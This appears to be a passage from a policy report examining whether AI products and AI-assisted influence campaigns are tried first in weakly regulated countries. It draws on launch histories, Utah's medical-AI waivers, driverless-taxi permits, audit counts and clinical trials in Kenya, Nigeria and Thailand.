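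Investigators can also be slow to find what local people have already noticed. Nigerians were complaining that one of Archimedes' invented newspapers was "selling fake news" at least two months before Facebook removed it. Facebook found the network more than six years after the network's first advertisement.

Such delays can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an operator begins in a poor country in January 2024 and in a rich one in July. If investigators take three years to notice the first campaign and six months to notice the second, the rich country will seem to have been targeted two years before the poor one. Campaigns that nobody discovers cause the same error. This bias probably hides some early use in weakly overseen countries, so the lack of a clear sequence from poor countries to rich ones is only modest evidence against the testing-ground claim.

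Detection has probably become harder since 2019. Grossman and colleagues relied on CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public Facebook posts, which Meta shut down in 2024. Stanford wound down most of their research group that year. Platforms have also cut back the teams that looked for covert campaigns, according to Lawfare.

Some conclusions about where techniques appeared first are still safe, because they require only one early case in a strictly regulated country. A Belgian party published a fabricated video of Donald Trump in 2018, almost two years before a politician in Delhi used AI to appear to speak other languages in campaign videos. In December 2019, Facebook removed a large network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces and had a mainly American audience. The Slovak recording and STOIC's work in Canada and the United States are later examples. None of these techniques was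 confined to weakly regulated countries before it reached stricter ones.

Nobody can yet say where most AI-assisted campaigns start, or whether operators tend to try their riskiest methods first in weakly overseen countries. Platforms already have records that could answer much of the first question. For each network they remove, including the small ones they do not normally announce, they could publish when it created its accounts and which countries it targeted.

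## Whether AI products are released first where rules are weak

Companies, unlike covert operators, announce where they launch, so anyone can check the order in which countries received an AI product. The launches of 2024 to 2026 mostly contradict the claim that companies release AI products first where rules are weak. General assistants appeared first in the United States and often reached the European Union months later. Companies did try new prices first in large, poorer countries. The trials with the most obvious physical risks, those of self-driving cars and AI that prescribes medicine, took place where governments had invited them, including Utah and the Gulf.

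| Product | First market | Later markets | Stated reason for the order | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | United States, September 2023 | Thirteen more countries, April 2024; EU, March 2025 | Europe's "complex regulatory system" | EU data protection law; no general federal privacy law in the US |
| Google AI Overviews | United States, May 2024 | Over 100 countries by the end of 2024; eight EU countries, March 2025; Middle East and North Africa, May 2025 | Compliance with EU and national law | EU digital law; French rules on paying publishers |
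| Apple Intelligence | United States, October 2024 | iPhones in the EU, April 2025 | "Regulatory uncertainties" | EU competition law for large platforms |
| Google AI Mode | United States, spring 2025 | India and Britain; 180 more countries; much of Europe, October 2025 | Regulatory uncertainty, for France only | As for AI Overviews |
| ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription | India, August 2025 | 170 more countries, then worldwide in January 2026 | Affordability | Indian data law passed but not yet in operation |
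| Advertising in ChatGPT | United States, announced January 2026 | None announced at the time | Keeping cheap plans available | American consumer protection law |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals | Utah, January 2026 | None yet | Evidence for legislators | State licensing and prescribing laws waived |
| Nolla's AI-issued acne prescriptions | Utah, October 2026, at first with a doctor's prior approval | None yet | Demand for new healthcare options | State licensing law waived for a year |
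| WeRide's driverless taxis on Uber | Abu Dhabi, November 2025 | Madrid, planned for the end of 2026 | Official support | Permit after road tests; supervised cars in Spain |
| Waymo's freeway rides | Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, November 2025 | Miami and Austin | Gradual expansion | State rules; barred in California from November 2026 |

These are well-known products, mostly from large American companies. A small company that tried a chatbot only in Zambia would probably not have attracted enough coverage to be listed.

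### Assistants that reach Europe late

Meta unveiled its assistant in the United States in September 2023 and launched it in the EU in March 2025, according to The News' *Meta to bring generative AI assistant to EU this week* (2025). In between, it released the English version in thirteen other countries, including Australia and Canada as well as Nigeria, Malawi and Zambia. Nigerians got the assistant seven months after Americans and eleven months before Germans.

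Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, delayed Meta AI's European release in June 2024 because Meta wanted to train its AI on European users' data, according to ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025). The version eventually released there worked in six languages and could not make or edit images. Meta had not trained it on EU users' data, according to Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations*. The regulator had changed this first version, but a month after its release Meta said it would resume training on European adults' public posts and comments (Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025)).

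Google also released AI Overviews, which place a machine-written summary above the usual search results, in the United States before the EU. The American launch came in May 2024, and within days some summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, which Google hurried to fix. The feature reached more than 100 countries that year, but MLex's *Google rolls out generative-AI search engine in EU countries* (2025) reports that Google held it back in the EU to make sure it complied with European and national law. Americans had been finding its faults for ten months when Budaraju (2025), in *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*, announced it for Germany, Italy and Spain.

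Companies have an interest in blaming European law, because each delay gives them an argument for loosening it. In June 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give competitors fairer access (DW, *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*, 2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, replied that Apple had in effect admitted that its AI was "another way of disabling competition". The law firm Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence* quotes both sides.

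Language may explain Apple's delay just as well. American iPhone owners got the features in October 2024, while European owners waited until April 2025 (iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.4 brings Apple Intelligence to EU iPhone owners*). But Apple also added French, German, Italian and Spanish that April, and Mac owners in the EU could already use the English version. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April* concluded that there was functionally no delay. That goes too far, since a French speaker with good English could have used the features on a Mac but not on a phone. According to the Apple news site MacTrast, Apple also kept withholding two features for connecting or sharing screens, which translation can't explain.

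Google's launches make it easier to separate the effects of language and law. Google brought AI Overviews to the Middle East and North Africa in May 2025, when it added Arabic, two months after launching the product in Germany (Google's *Bringing AI Overviews to MENA, and in Arabic globally* (2025)). The region includes Egypt, which did not get the product early despite weak enforcement; the detailed rules for its data protection law had not yet been issued.

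France is the best evidence that law affects where AI products are released. Google tested AI Mode, a chatbot version of search, for two months before opening it to all Americans in May 2025, according to Engadget's *Google Search AI Mode is now available in more languages and regions*. Google then released it in India and Britain, followed by more than 180 countries in English, as the company announced in *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*. In October, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) announced another forty countries and territories. The expansion added the French language and included Germany and Spain, but not France. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, blamed "regulatory uncertainty in France", the technology news site Thurrott reported.

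France and Germany apply the same EU law, and the French version was ready, so the cause must have been specific to France. Youboox's *Google's AI feature on hold in most EU member states* (2025) points to France's strict rules on copyright and on paying publishers for using their articles. Google may also have withheld the product to strengthen its position in a dispute over those payments, but in either case a national rule changed where the product was released.

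If the United States counts as the testing ground, three of the four conditions hold for these assistants. Companies used them there first, learned from the results and then took them to stricter markets. But nothing suggests that American companies chose the United States for its rules, since they would launch in their home country and first language anyway. European law explains only why the assistants reached Europeans later. American rules were permissive, but the country also had an active press and courts, so its oversight was not weak in the relevant sense.

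The laws behind these delays dealt with personal data, competition and payments to publishers. None required a company to show that its assistant would not manipulate people.

### ChatGPT Go and prices tried in India

In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, less than five dollars. Subscribers got ten times the free version's message and image limits and could pay through UPI, India's instant payment system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Go in India for ₹399 a month* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company would learn from feedback in India before expanding to other countries.

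OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) reports that the plan reached 170 more countries after India, then went on sale worldwide in January 2026, at eight dollars a month in the United States. OpenAI said strong early use helped inform the decision to expand. This is good evidence that the company released the plan in one market, learned from its use there and applied the lessons elsewhere. India fits the strict definition of a testing ground better than any of the countries where Cambridge Analytica worked.

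The case fails to show that OpenAI chose India because its rules were weak. India had a data protection law from 2023, but the government did not issue the detailed rules until November 2025, so oversight of personal data was weak at the launch. However, a company is allowed to sell a cheap subscription in almost any country, including the strictest ones, so OpenAI had nothing to gain from a weak regulator. India also had other attractions. It had the largest number of students using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2025), and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "especially focused" on bringing products there (TelecomTalk (2025)).

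A company also needs to test prices in a market it can separate from others. If OpenAI had offered its cheaper plan to a random tenth of Americans, the others would soon have found out and complained, and some who were paying twenty dollars for ChatGPT Plus would have switched. Far fewer people in India could afford Plus, so offering a cheaper plan there put less revenue at risk.

OpenAI then offered Indians a free year of Go from 4 November 2025 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025)). Google gave customers of the phone network Jio eighteen free months of its paid Gemini plan, and the search company Perplexity gave customers of Jio's rival Airtel a free year of its paid plan. Google also launched a cheaper plan in Indonesia in September 2025, four months before bringing it to the United States.

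These offers are mainly attempts to win customers. They carry some risk, because people who get used to a free assistant may find it hard to give up, and their conversations may help train the company's next model. The first of the free years ended in November 2026, when OpenAI could see how many Indians would start paying. The results may not apply elsewhere, since few other countries combine such low incomes with so many users.

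Advertising is closer to an influence tool than a discount is. A company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to steer conversations towards their products, even if it promises not to. When OpenAI announced that Go would be available worldwide, it also said it would begin testing advertisements in the United States, in both the free version and Go. If it had wanted to test its more sensitive ideas where oversight was weakest, India would have been the obvious place, because many people there were already on the plan. It probably chose the United States because advertisers pay more to reach Americans. This is one decision by one company, but it doesn't fit the pattern that the testing-ground claim predicts.

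### Utah's waivers for medical AI

Utah invites companies to test products that its laws would otherwise forbid. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that exempts a company from particular state laws, usually for twelve months, while the state collects data. The Utah Department of Commerce, which runs the office, calls this "regulatory mitigation, not endorsement".

The agreement that attracted the most attention was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Utah suspended rules on professional licences, on who may perform which medical tasks and on remote prescribing, and planned to show legislators the results (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). A renewal costs four dollars. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can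 act alone and doctors review about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The pilot began in January 2026. In April the state's medical licensing board urged the office to suspend it (the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to change the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Without that review, it said, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state replied that the AI must pass complex cases to a doctor and that patients can always ask for one (Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026)).

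The early results are inconclusive. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office rated the known disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor to moderate risks. But a doctor was still authorising every renewal, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. Outside testers also found ways a hostile user might exploit it. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

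In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's app photographs an adult's face, asks for a medical history and chooses among approved creams for mild or moderate acne. Doctors gradually withdraw over three stages, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
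- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, gives a stricter version of the opening stage, in which two doctors approve each prescription. It describes the final sample as 10% a month. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

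Those thresholds are less demanding than they sound. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so the company believed it had cleared the 95% bar in advance. In the opening stage, doctors should catch dangerous prescriptions before anyone uses them, which makes a serious adverse event unlikely however bad the AI is. A group of 500 patients can also be too small to reveal rare harms. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.999^500) that none of the 500 would be seriously harmed. Accepting this uncertainty is sensible for acne creams, but the same numbers would be much weaker grounds for trusting an AI with heart medicine.

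The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design because human review becomes occasional just as the AI starts to act alone. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, adds that Bressman does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants standards comparable to those for human doctors.

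Nolla's patients have more protection than a trial in a weakly overseen market would give them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and from selling patients' data. The office also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic, because it included members of the medical board this time. The weakest point is probably that the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, said that they submit monthly reports on how many patients they have served and "any outcomes they've observed" (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

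Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company chose Utah because it saw demand for new kinds of healthcare. Demand cannot be the whole reason. Nolla had already treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway, and in September 2025 it began selling an acne service in more than forty American states, with clinicians reviewing the treatment plans (Nolla Health, 2025). People wait for dermatologists in all of those states, but Nolla arranged to phase out a doctor's prior approval only in Utah, which had lifted its licensing rules.

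The Utah pilots meet the criteria of first use and learning, and lighter rules were clearly a reason for choosing the state. But oversight there is not weak, because regulators know about the trials, receive reports and can stop them. Transfer of the results elsewhere is still only hoped for. According to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Arizona and Texas have created similar schemes and Wyoming is preparing one. These states could accept Utah's results, but the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah cannot waive federal law, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

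### Driverless cars in American states and the Gulf

Driverless taxi companies cannot launch everywhere at once because they need maps, garages and usually official permission in each city. This gives governments unusual influence over where trials happen, and American states have competed to host them.

Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest case of a company leaving a strict regulator for a lax one. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because it had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them and mocked California's rules. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Arizona then suspended Uber's tests. The selection condition holds here almost by the company's own admission, though Arizona is part of a rich country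 and the death was headline news within a day.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, did not avoid California in the same way. It opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas on the same day as in Phoenix, and by November 2026 it was also using freeways in Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

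That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction stays until the company corrects the faults.

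The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways in every state, so a strict regulator also protected people in places with lighter rules. This was the company's second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. TikTok, by contrast, withdrew its rewards scheme only in the EU, and Meta verified all advertisers only where the law required it. Waymo had more reason to act everywhere because its cars run much the same software in Texas as in California. If one had crashed at a construction site in Austin days after a Californian regulator described the danger, the company would have found it very hard to defend itself in court.

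Gulf governments have courted driverless-car companies even more actively. Abu Dhabi announced the start of commercial driverless services in November 2025, with help from a government laboratory for new regulations (Abu Dhabi Mobility's *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region* (2025)). It gave the first permits to partnerships involving two Chinese companies, WeRide and Baidu, after tests of the cars' sensors and their behaviour in real traffic. WeRide's cars had by then covered 800,000 kilometres in the city, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Under supervision of Smart and Autonomous Systems Council*. Two weeks later, Abu Dhabi became the first city outside the United States with driverless rides on Uber (2025).

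Baidu's service in Dubai began in March 2026, and in August Baidu also began offering rides through Uber, at first in two coastal districts (Cabral (2026), *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). A Baidu manager quoted in *Letter from Mideast* (Xia (2026)) credits the country's modern infrastructure, demand and "efficient regulation" with letting companies move quickly from testing to business. This comes close to naming regulation as a reason for launching there, although a manager speaking to Chinese state media about a host government was unlikely to call its rules weak.

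Authorities in the United Arab Emirates test self-driving cars and can withdraw a permit at once, but newspapers there cannot freely criticise the government, so the public might never hear about a serious fault. California's problem with Waymo became widely known partly because a driver filmed one of the cars and posted the video online.

Baidu had been carrying passengers in driverless cars in the Chinese city of Wuhan since 2022, before these cars ran without drivers in the Gulf. WeRide does not appear to have sought out weak regulators either. It holds permits in China, Singapore, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the United States, France, Belgium, Switzerland and Spain, according to Sina Auto's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照 Robotaxi商业化服务年内上线* (2026). These countries have little in common, though all were willing to issue a permit and most have customers with money.

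Madrid is a limited example of a company using experience from one market in another. WeRide and Uber hope to start a commercial service there by the end of 2026 (Monika (2026), in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). WeRide will bring experience from Abu Dhabi, but its Spanish permit still starts with 20 supervised cars (Popa (2026), in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*). ("Level 4" means that a car can drive itself within a defined area without a human ready to take over.) Each car must carry a safety operator, though WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi had been carrying passengers without one for ten months.

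### Companions and health chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Companions raise particular worries about manipulation because a company that earns money from attention or subscriptions benefits when users grow attached and find it hard to leave. The American companies behind Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known companions, offered them online to people in many countries without first trying them in a poor country.

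Most of the known harms and official responses have been in rich countries. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of risks to children, and later fined its maker five million euros. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters for months. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18 in November 2025, a few weeks before a California law on companion chatbots took effect.

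The location of known cases reflects where harm is detected more than where it happened. A Florida court will hear a case against a Californian company, and reporters will read the filings. A family in the Philippines with the same complaint would find it much harder to sue, and perhaps nobody would connect a death there with a chatbot.

Utah is again the exception. It signed a mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot that schools can offer to teenagers, before it signed those for prescriptions (National Law Review). Teenagers in distress are easier to influence than adults with acne, and harm to them may be harder to detect from a monthly report.

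Health chatbots have been released in a similar order to general assistants. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions, but left out the EU, Switzerland and Britain at first. Only Americans could connect their medical records. However, hundreds of millions of people were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms, so the risk began before the launch. Tools for doctors and nurses follow a different path, which includes clinical trials in Kenya.

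### Governments that acted before richer ones

Poorer countries sometimes respond quickly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later.

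People in rich countries could use the feature at the same time as people in Indonesia and Malaysia, so those two countries were not a testing ground for it. The two governments acted first because blocking is quick. A government that can order local internet providers to block a service does not need to prove a case against a foreign company, whereas the European Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's defence. Similarly, Kenya suspended the iris-scanning project World in 2023, months before Spain did.

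Blocking a product quickly has drawbacks, because a block removes lawful uses along with harmful ones, people can get around it with a virtual private network, and a government can use the same power against its critics. The blocks on Grok did help put pressure on xAI, though the company also faced threats from London, Brussels and California. In mid-January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also said that it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal, so this protection depended on whether local law covered them. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after xAI promised safeguards.

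The Grok case is evidence against using a country's wealth as a measure of its oversight. Indonesia had a weaker data protection system than Britain but stopped Grok sooner.

### What still differs after a worldwide release

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to people in most of the world, including free users. Launches like this have no first country, and chatbot companies have less need for one than Facebook did. Facebook had to change the feed for a whole country to see how readers and publishers would affect each other. A chatbot mostly talks to one person at a time, so a company can give a new version to a random 1% of users, wherever they live, and compare them with the rest. These users may not know they are in an experiment.

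This also helps explain the exceptions. Prices still vary by country because incomes and payment systems do, and cars and prescriptions need permission from a local authority. A change to a chatbot's personality doesn't depend on local incomes or payment systems and doesn't need local permission, so a company that wanted to make its assistant more flattering or harder to leave would have little reason to try it abroad first.

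What differs by country is now less the date of arrival than the protection around the product.

Google released AI Overviews in Britain only to users over 18. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply extra safeguards to teenagers. It introduced this later in the EU than elsewhere because of regional requirements, which shows that strict rules can delay protections as well as risks.

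When Meta resumed training AI on Europeans' public posts, it sent them a form for objecting, which it did not send to Americans. In some countries, Meta's smart glasses could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at before they could do so in the EU.

**Language** also affects who gets a product first, regardless of how strict a country's rules are. The first languages Google added to AI Mode after English were Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese (Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Mode beyond English*), which are spoken in large markets, both rich and poor. Speakers of smaller languages often wait longer for an official version. They can usually type in their own language anyway, though the maker may hardly have checked the product in that language.

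Complaint channels may matter most, because they determine whether anyone finds out about a fault. Meta paused its plan to train AI on users' posts after privacy activists complained to European regulators. A patient in Utah can report a bad prescription to the state office that allowed it. In a country with no working regulator, a person with the same complaint can usually take it only to the company.

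## Where evidence about AI safety comes from and how far it carries

Weak complaint channels help explain why a country can have many AI systems but produce very little evidence about them. The systems score people, advise them or talk to them, but evidence exists only if someone measures the results and publishes them. A company can learn a great deal from a country without sharing its findings, and a ministry can run a system for years without finding out whether it works.

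### Counting the audits

An independent audit is an assessment of a specific deployed system by someone other than its maker or operator, with documented findings. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined. They found no full audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, a 2024 inventory they cite lists 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, concentrated in welfare, health, education, justice and security.

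A ratio of audits to algorithms would be misleading. The 234 algorithms come from one region, and the inventory's compilers mostly could not tell whether the systems were in use. The audits come from several regions, and their total depends on what counts as an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit in much the same way, but also include systems that are close to being used. Only ten to fifteen cases meet their strictest definition. It is unclear how they reached the larger total, because they also describe thirteen lighter assessments of their own in Africa and Asia and more than a dozen that a Chilean university published as summaries, which together exceed twenty.

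The authors have a stake in the result. Eticas, an auditing organisation whose work makes up much of the record, published the paper, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. The authors want development funders to require independent evaluation, which would create work for organisations like theirs. But a critic could easily refute the count by listing any audits the authors missed.

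The paper probably missed some work that goes by another name. For example, medical researchers have published a large trial of an AI system in Kenyan clinics, which examines a deployed system's effects much as an audit would, although some of the researchers work for the clinics. The paper also has no matching count for rich countries. It reports that 524 British firms sell AI assurance, but that figure counts firms rather than published findings. Published audits are clearly rare in poorer countries, but the paper doesn't show how much rarer they are than in rich ones.

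The few audits that exist have found serious faults. In 2022, court-ordered technical examinations in Buenos Aires showed that police had used a system for recognising fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A court declared the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit software that matches citizens' records across government databases, but could not get access to it.

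### Where researchers look

Academic research has a similar gap, even for services that anyone can test from anywhere. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms such as search engines and social networks. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of these, 100 included data from the United States, two from Nigeria and one from Kenya. About three quarters examined content in English. None focused on Hindi, which has around 600 million speakers.

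The location of researchers explains part of this pattern, since 96 of the papers had an author at an American institution. Lack of access cannot explain it, because a researcher in Zurich can query a search engine in Hindi as easily as in German. Urman and colleagues searched for papers only in English, which could have exaggerated the pattern, but trial searches in six other languages found no further audits that met their criteria.

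Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit this review with finding that 84% of platform audits used Western samples, but the figure comes from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which covered many kinds of research on people, including platform audits. It examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in AI. Of these, 84% relied only on participants from Western countries, and 63% only on Americans.

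The skew matters because the same software can behave differently in different places. As Urman and colleagues point out, a recommendation algorithm chooses from the content available, which differs between languages. If an American audit found that the algorithm favours right-wing posts, that would be weak evidence of what it shows people in a country with nine parties or with censorship.

### Clinical assistants in Kenya and Nigeria

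Some of the most careful evidence about AI in everyday medicine comes from Africa. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but no medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

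*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction in early 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics, and the study compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

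OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. Kenyan authorities approved the study, and an ethics committee decided that the general consent form Penda's patients had signed was enough.

The doctors judged only the notes and never saw the patients. The tool encouraged officers to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. Two doctors reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

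The results depended on management as well as software. In the first month, treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could have been due to chance. The larger reduction came after Penda had fixed faults in the tool, begun coaching officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a stricter test, a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. This time researchers asked each patient for written consent, and experts judged whether the treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit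 is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

Reviewers again rated the notes and treatment plans written with the tool higher. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Their experts checked 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

An experiment in two clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano helps explain why notes can improve when patients' results do not (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans, and revised them after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the two versions of each plan without knowing which was which. No patient received treatment based on the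 model's advice.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. A language model can work only from what the health worker has written, so if the worker misses a symptom, neither the model nor a reviewer who sees only the notes can take it into account. Missed symptoms are only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'.

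The Kenyan and Nigerian studies suggest that reviews of clinical notes overstate how much an AI assistant helps patients, which is useful for clinics in rich countries to know too. The studies also show that exposing even a small number of patients to AI can be informative. More is publicly known about how AI performed at two clinics in Kano than about how most of the 234 Latin American systems have performed.

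### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treating this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can prevent blindness if doctors find it in time. Google developed a system to detect it in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such an algorithm on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these photographs were clear enough to grade, but a working clinic cannot guarantee that every photograph will be.

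Google's researchers then observed and interviewed nurses using the system at 11 Thai clinics (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). They found that local conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. Nurses often took photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist even though their eyes might have been healthy.

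A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. But a specialist also checked every photograph as a safeguard, so the study is better evidence of the system's accuracy than of what would happen if clinics relied on it alone.

Regulation may have influenced where Google ran these studies. The company had European clearance, which covered Thailand, but was still waiting for American approval. Thailand also had an obvious need. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, it had 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. The researchers published their findings, including the problems, so anyone planning to use similar software in a busy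 clinic can learn from them.

### Carrying a result to another population

Transportability is the question of whether a result found in one population can be carried to another, and with what adjustment. The simplest adjustment is called reweighting. Researchers divide people into groups, measure the effect in each group, and then average those effects using the new population's mix:

*effect in the new place = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's share in the new place)*

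Suppose an AI assistant reduces error rates by 8 percentage points for novice health workers and by 1 point for experts. A study in a country where 80% of the workers are novices would find an average reduction of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1, or 6.6 points. At a hospital in another country, where only 20% of the workers are novices, the expected reduction would be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.4 points. If the hospital's managers relied on the study's average, they would expect almost three times the actual benefit.

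By the same reasoning, a tool may work better in a new place than where it was tested. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback, which probably left less room for improvement. They suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more.

The Kano experiment is a reason for caution about that prediction. Health workers there adopted about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Beginners have more to gain from good advice than experts, but may also find it harder to recognise bad advice. They therefore may not always gain most, and the 8 points in the example need to be measured.

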